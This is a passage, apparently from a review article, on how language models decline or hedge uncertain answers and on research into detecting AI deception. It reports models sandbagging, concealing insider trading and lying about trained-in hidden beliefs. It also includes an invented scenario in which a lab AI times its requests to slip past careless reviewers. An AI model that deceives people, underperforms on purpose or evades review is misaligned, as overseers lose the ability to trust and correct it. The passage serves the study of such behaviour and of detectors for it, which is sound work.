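Some critics object that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be small, such as a mark on a single date. Other critics fear that work on hedging will take effort away from teaching models more facts, but Yona and colleagues reply that developers already have strong reasons to teach them. A third group holds that models encode the truth and researchers only need better probes, and Gekhman and colleagues' results give this view some support. Yona and colleagues welcome the search for better probes but doubt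 that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact. It may not have to, since separate probes for common kinds of question would already help.

Hedging also doesn't improve separation. If the wording follows the model's confidence exactly, a reader who ignores hedged answers gets the same risk and coverage as a program with a threshold. But hedging lets each reader choose the threshold. Someone picking a film may act on an answer with 60% confidence that a pharmacist would ignore. A model that always gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago, which is wrong, would be perfectly faithful if it said so without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and see no remedy except more knowledge.

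### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". To find out whether this works better than a threshold, they have to compare the two at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models, one that attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

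They split the risk at a given coverage into parts:

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*(answering) − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*(distinguishing)

*G*(answering) is the number of the original model's errors that training corrects, minus the number of its right answers that training spoils, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*(distinguishing) is the share of declined questions the original model would have got wrong. A threshold doesn't change the answers, so its *G*(answering) is zero. In the thousand-answer example, 185 of the 260 declined answers were wrong, so the formula gives 0.25/0.74 − (0.26/0.74) × 0.71, or 8.8%, as before.

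Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that rewards a right answer with 1 point, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and three collections of factual questions. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% when the original models instead declined questions based on a threshold for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It was 59.5% when the threshold was on answer probability. On average, training therefore made the models no better at choosing which questions to decline than repeated sampling from the original models. TruthRL still had the lower error rate because training also improved its answers.

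This suggested a simpler approach, training the model only to answer correctly and then applying a threshold. The table gives average error rates among the answers shown, at the same coverage as each trained method. R-Tuning teaches a model to add that it is sure or unsure, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for declining.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Original model, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy training, threshold on a probe |
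|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The recipe's advantage over TruthRL is small and uneven. It did better in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for declining. It was 5 points better on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length, and 0.3 points worse on average on the other two models. A threshold is also easier to adjust than TruthRL's reward for declining. Changing that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved TruthRL's coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, and each change required a new training run.

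Training Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy often made its probabilities, samples and self-checks much worse at picking out errors. A probe refitted after training still detected errors almost as well as before, but this method requires access to the model's internal states and fresh labels. The probes were also trained and tested on questions from the same collection, which favours them.

A model can also decide whether to attempt a question before it writes any answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. When they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate explanations from a stronger model, it chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, so it would have done better to attempt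 every problem. The model was well calibrated overall but poor at discrimination, meaning that it often misjudged which problems it could solve. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

This kind of training can also change the ability the model is supposed to judge. When Yang and colleagues trained six models to output only a decision, they kept on average just a third of their original mathematics performance. With reinforcement learning, the models kept all of it. On a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of decision, the reinforcement-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, against 0.78 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The gain in accuracy over sampling is slight, but the model doesn't need to write five solutions first.

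### Guarantees about the error rate

A threshold that gave 5% errors last month may have done so by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that luck is unlikely to be the explanation. They take a calibration set, which is a set of questions with known answers, and count how many answers *n* each candidate threshold would accept and what share *e* of those are wrong. Then they calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. The simpler of their two formulas, with a probability γ of being too low, is

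limit = *e* + √(ln(1/γ) / (2*n*))

If 30 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong and γ is 0.05, the limit is 3% plus 3.9%, or 6.9%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact method for such counts, gives about 4%. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose limit is below the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

With semantic entropy as the score and a target error rate of 10%, the exact method kept the average error rates of seven open models between 8.6% and 9.2% on new trivia questions. At that target, Qwen2.5-3B could answer 52% of the questions and Qwen2.5-14B nearly all of them. A 5% target was harder to meet. Llama 3.1 8B met it while answering 72% of the questions, but for Vicuna-7B the method found no qualifying threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data.

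The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set and that the model and its settings stay the same. A new topic, a software update or a change in the world can violate this assumption. For example, a correct answer can become wrong when an office-holder resigns. Users can also violate it if they learn which questions the system answers and start asking different ones.

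Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across the answers shown. Suppose a system shows 1,000 answers with 50 errors, and 40 of those errors are among 100 answers about medicine. The system meets its 5% target, but a patient who asks only medical questions gets a wrong answer 40% of the time.

The promise also covers only what the labels measure. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was high enough, and a wrong date can score as very similar to the right one. Their theorem also counts "unattainable" as a success, so it can hold even when the few thresholds that qualify have error rates above the target. On a test of common sense, Vicuna-13B had a qualifying threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and its average error rate in those was 5.5%.

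The experiments also depart from the theorem. The theorem fixes *K* candidate thresholds in advance and divides the permitted probability of failure by *K*, to account for the chance that one of many candidates passes by luck. The experiments skip this correction and take the candidates from the calibration data. Dong and Shinnou justify this by a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that procedure has to stop at the first failure, and theirs continues. The proof therefore doesn't cover the reported runs, although most of them stayed below the target.

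### Current frontier models

The leading models now decline some questions by themselves, and public tests measure how often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining has no effect. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0.

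A year later, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 67, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real improvement is larger than the difference in scores. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, it gets about 12% wrong and declines, or only partly answers, about 9%, which would make about 13% of its full answers wrong.

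Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are much more cautious. Both have a "hallucination rate" of 4%, the lowest on the list. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Fable 5.2 would be at about 57% by the same measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the company's general intelligence index partly to lower hallucination.

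A low hallucination rate does not by itself show good separation, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on the list at 8%. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it is no higher than 64, which means Argon answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. If it answered 60% correctly, it would get fewer than 2% of all questions wrong, and under 3% of its full answers would be errors. That is far better than the systems in Yona and colleagues' simulation, but the published figures don't include how many right answers Argon withheld to achieve it.

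These results also don't show whether Argon or Fable 5.2 is better at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones, because the two models answer different shares of the questions. A fair test would keep only Fable 5.2's most confident answers, as many as Argon gives, and count the errors among them.

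## Experiments on deception and misgeneralization

A benchmark such as AA-Omniscience counts all wrong answers alike, whether the model didn't know the fact or knew it and wrote something else. The second kind of error may be easier to detect. If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city, its internal states may look much like those behind a right answer. If it says so because a user told it to lie, its internal states contain traces of the instruction, and probably of the true answer too, since a model that can't identify the right city can't reliably avoid it.

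Researchers differ in how strictly they define deliberate deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the looser notion of a knowing falsehood, a response with at least one statement that the model believes to be false. An honest mistake meets neither definition. Below, "lie" means any knowing falsehood, strategic or not.

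### Deception without a deceptive part

Some alignment researchers think a capable AI system could deceive people without having any part devoted to deception. It would need only goals, general problem-solving skill, and a situation in which misleading someone helps it reach those goals.

Suppose a system sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that resembles deception. Staff stop to review long instructions, which causes delays. The system treats these delays like any other obstacle, so it looks for patterns in past delays and searches for a schedule that avoids them. The schedule it finds happens to send requests when the reviewers are least careful. No single step was about misleading anyone, and the system needs all of those steps for honest work. Training it never to take them would make it much less useful. Deception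 helps the system reach its goal because of how the world works, and a better problem-solver is more likely to come across that fact.

The story is invented and its details are improbable, but it gives good reason to doubt that a system that avoids crude deception while it is weak will still avoid deception when it is more capable. It gives less support to the idea that nobody could tell honest plans from deceptive ones, since the two may share every type of step and still differ as wholes. In the story, the chosen schedule depends on a quantity that tracks how closely each staff member checks requests. An observer who worked out what that quantity stood for would have evidence that no single step provides. ARC has left open whether anyone could do this with a reasonable amount of computation.

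### Lies and honest mistakes

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an early lie detector that does not use the model's internal states. After a suspicious answer, the program asks a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a classifier predicts from the replies whether the model had been lying. The researchers also took models that were answering truthfully, replaced their correct answers with incorrect ones, and asked the same follow-up questions. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it was responding to something about a model that lies, and a false statement in the conversation was not enough to trigger it. It would presumably miss most hallucinations for the same reason.

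*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates the two kinds of falsehood by how often they occur:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

If a model is right 90% of the time when it answers normally and 15% of the time when told to lie, its error rates are 0.10 and 0.85. Some of the errors in the second case would be ones the model would have made anyway, so the second error rate measures lying properly only on questions the model can answer correctly.

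Joglekar and colleagues (2025), whom Yona and colleagues cite, found that confession training worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations. This fits the idea that a model usually has something to report after a deliberate violation but often has nothing to report after an honest mistake.

A confession can also be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. None of these models had received Joglekar and colleagues' training, so the figures apply to simply asking a model about itself.

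### A probe for the intention to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built what is probably the best-known deception probe, which later papers call the Apollo probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then insert the beginning of a statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as though the model had written it. The inserted words are the same under both instructions. The researchers also discard the last five tokens, so the probe never sees whether the statement turns out to be true. What it learns is to tell the two instructions apart from the internal state at each remaining token. To score a new response of *n* tokens, the program takes the average:

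*s* = (1/*n*) Σ **w** · **h**ₜ

where **h**ₜ is the internal state at token *t* and **w** is the list of weights.

The probe distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, even though its training examples contained no lies by the model. In the tests, models concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging) or played deceptive characters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

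That last figure was too high. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code pooled the tokens of many ordinary responses and set the threshold so that 99% of the *tokens* scored below it. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, 99% of the *responses* must score below it, and a response's score is the average of its tokens' scores. With the threshold set correctly, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

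A probe that detects 73% of deceptive responses may still be useful, depending on how common deception is. If 10 responses in 10,000 were deceptive, it would catch about seven of them and also flag about 100 honest ones.

### Different lies, different probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe in Gemma 2 9B on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses, where its average AUROC was 0.689. They then wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and trained a separate probe on each pair.

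| Test material | Original instructions, AUROC | Best specialised probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Pressure to lie about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A single probe chosen for its average performance reached only 0.721. The right-hand column overstates how well the specialised probes perform, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best one for each collection after seeing the results. To check how much this mattered, they split each collection in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. In artificial tests where they knew the kind of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

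The 0.374 means that the original probe tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In one example, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. Gemma answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for lying. A probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth classified the same answer correctly.

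Despite these failures, the internal states may still contain the needed information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a collection and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. This may partly reflect quirks of each collection, such as its topics. But for the kinds of deception tested, an engineer with the right kind of labelled examples could separate individual responses almost perfectly.

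*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-playing scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of responses about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target material scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The role-playing examples contained directions that would have transferred, but the probe had put most of its weight on others.

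To find better directions without any target examples, Yoo and Skapars identified the 100 directions along which the internal states varied most. For each one, they had a language model describe how the responses at its two ends differed, then rate how likely that difference was to apply outside role-playing. Restricting a probe to the 19 top-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

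### Models trained to lie

In nearly all these experiments, a prompt gave the model its reason to lie. A model trained to hide something might leave different traces. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared the two cases directly.

The test for prompted lies used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and added pressure, role-play or a plain instruction to lie. It covered 31 open models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. Four kinds of detector all tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

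The trained lies came from 13 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, made from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman but denies having any such belief. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but says it has no information when asked whether the user is male or female. Other models deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, or invent citations about AI safety, and deny doing so.

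The detectors had to distinguish these denials from honest answers to similar questions. For example, the same model is telling the truth when it says, in almost the same words, that it doesn't know the user's hair colour.

| Detector | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
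| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three got much worse, but balanced accuracy understates how well the Apollo probe still separated lies from honest answers. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that a randomly chosen lie had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold using ordinary responses to everyday requests, and it evidently worked poorly for these denials.

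The two probes also seem to decline for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender in an unmodified Qwen model's prompt, the Apollo probe was again at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. This suggests that the Apollo probe fails on this style of lie, whereas training makes the other probe less accurate.

A fourth detector, another language model, did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read everything the suspect model had written, including its reasoning before the answer. This gave it an unfair advantage over the probes, because when Cooney and colleagues built the model organisms, they kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

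To label a statement as a lie, researchers need to know what the model believes, which is what a deception detector is meant to find out. They can therefore test detectors only on lies they can already recognise in some other way. Smith and colleagues consider this shortage of reliable labels the main obstacle in the field. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to a stick insect, which fools predators without planning to, than to a poker player, who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Smith and colleagues also doubt that a model playing a liar in a story is deceiving anyone. They found prompts that seemed to change what the model believed, which would make its false answer sincere.

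Cooney and colleagues checked some of their models with questions that depended on the hidden belief without mentioning it, such as the French translation. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. This is better evidence than they found for seven earlier families of model organism, but some labels may still be wrong. They conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, although a detector could contribute to a wider audit.

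### Reading the instruction instead of the lie

A very low score from a truth probe doesn't necessarily mean that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu (2026) shows this with a small game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value.

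Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a probe to read the true bit from conversations with allies. On new conversations with rivals, the probe's average AUROC was 0.006, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. But in every conversation with an ally, the true bit and the answer the model ought to give are the same. The training labels can't determine which of them the probe has learned. With rivals the two are always opposite, so for any such probe

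AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

A score of 0.006 for truth is the same as a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls the complete overlap of the two labels "perfect aliasing".

When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. An observer could compare the probe's output with the model's answer and flag every mismatch as a lie. This is the clearest support for the idea that a liar's internal states still contain the truth. However, this second probe had about twice as many examples as the first, and it needed labelled conversations with rivals, which nobody has for a model that has never been caught lying. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have found a copy of it rather than something the model worked out.

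In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model that had only been told to deceive rivals, the bit was unreadable up to layer 16 and fully readable in later layers, so simple copying can't explain this. Jayabahu failed to use reward to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit.

The Apollo probe's training has a related ambiguity. Its label records whether the model had an instruction to deceive, while its users want to know whether the model lied. Jayabahu calculates how often the two labels agree when each instruction is equally common and obeying the deceptive one means lying:

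agreement = ½[(1 − *d*(honest)) + *d*(deceptive)]

Here *d* is the share of answers that are lies under each instruction. Across five wordings, Gemma lied 12% of the time under the honest instruction and 85% under the deceptive one, which gives an agreement of 0.86. If a model obeyed both instructions perfectly, the agreement would be 1, and no test on such data could show which label a probe had learned.

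Jayabahu built probes of this type for the game and gave the model ready-made replies that said nothing about the bit, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still identified the deceptive instruction, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and new rounds of the game. Another test included the deceptive instruction in every conversation and measured whether a probe could distinguish cases where Gemma obeyed and lied from cases where it told the truth. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both, and their AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

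These results come from Jayabahu's own probes on a one-word game, so they don't refute the high scores in the original tests. But they fit the Boeing example, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noticed that their probe partly responds to whether a scenario is related to deception. Such a probe separates situations that invite deception from those that don't, which might help someone decide which conversations to inspect. To tell whether a particular answer is a lie, though, one needs a probe that separates individual outputs, and has to test it on lies and truths told under the same instruction.

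### A coin at the end of the level

Jayabahu's first probe misgeneralized. It fitted all its training examples by following a rule its maker hadn't intended, and this rule differed visibly from the intended one only when the situation changed. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had shown the same problem in 2022 with an agent that plays a video game.

In the game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

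On the training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that heads for the end behave identically. Watching them there is no help in finding out which kind one has. In terms of probability, each level multiplies the odds between the two explanations by

P(behaviour | seeks the coin) / P(behaviour | heads for the end)

and on every training level this ratio is 1. A million successful runs leave the odds where they started.

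Moving the coin changes the ratio. Suppose a coin-seeker picks up a moved coin 95% of the time, and an agent heading for the end does so 30% of the time because the coin happens to be in its way. A single miss favours the explanation that the agent is heading for the end by 0.70 to 0.05, or 14 to 1. Three pickups in a row favour coin-seeking by about 32 to 1.

Success on the training levels is good evidence that the agent can run, jump and avoid obstacles, but it isn't evidence of which rule the agent follows. No behavioural test can provide that evidence if the two rules agree in every condition tested. Failures are easy to recognise, since anyone can see whether the agent has picked up the coin. It is harder to tell which rule an agent follows before it fails, because a tester has to think of moving the coin. That test is obvious in hindsight for CoinRun, but the training text of a language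 model contains too many things that usually occur together for any tester to separate them all.

An engineer could look inside the network instead. An agent that seeks the coin has to locate it, while one that heads for the end of the level doesn't, so their internal states could differ even on levels where they behave the same way. But if the engineer trained a probe for the coin's position on those levels, it would have the same flaw as Jayabahu's first probe. The coin is at the end of the level in every example, so the probe might have learned either position.

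### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In CoinRun, the unintended rule was close to the intended one. Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

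Other kinds of training data have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers on a set of test questions from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. A test limited to finance questions would not have shown how far the misalignment extended beyond finance.

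Also in 2025, researchers at OpenAI looked for the change inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders to compare internal states before and after fine-tuning, and found several features they associated with misaligned "personas". The most important was a "toxic persona" feature. Its activity helped predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave, and steering the models with it made misbehaviour more or less frequent.

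A feature used in this way distinguishes affected models from unaffected ones, which helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't by itself identify the bad answers. In the Llama experiment, about 41 of every 100 answers from the affected model were misaligned. An observer who knew only that the model was affected, and so rejected everything it wrote, would also discard the other 59, and would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on that model's answers.

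In the Llama experiment, the researchers also tested steering, using a direction for honesty taken from the original, well-behaved model. Steering the fine-tuned model along this direction reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%. The original model's honesty direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning. But although the steered model scored higher on honesty than the original, it still gave misaligned answers at least a fifth of the time, so a lack of honesty can't account for all of the problem.

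A single signal may not be enough to identify every affected model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly. A single misalignment rate does not show this difference, so the paper's benchmark measures eight behaviours separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. The paper describes the cause of emergent misalignment as unsettled because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models, data and training methods.

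An affected model also misbehaves on some questions much more than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the internal states that the test questions produced in models before the narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these states how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to test first, but not to distinguish a good answer from a bad one when the model gives both to the same question.
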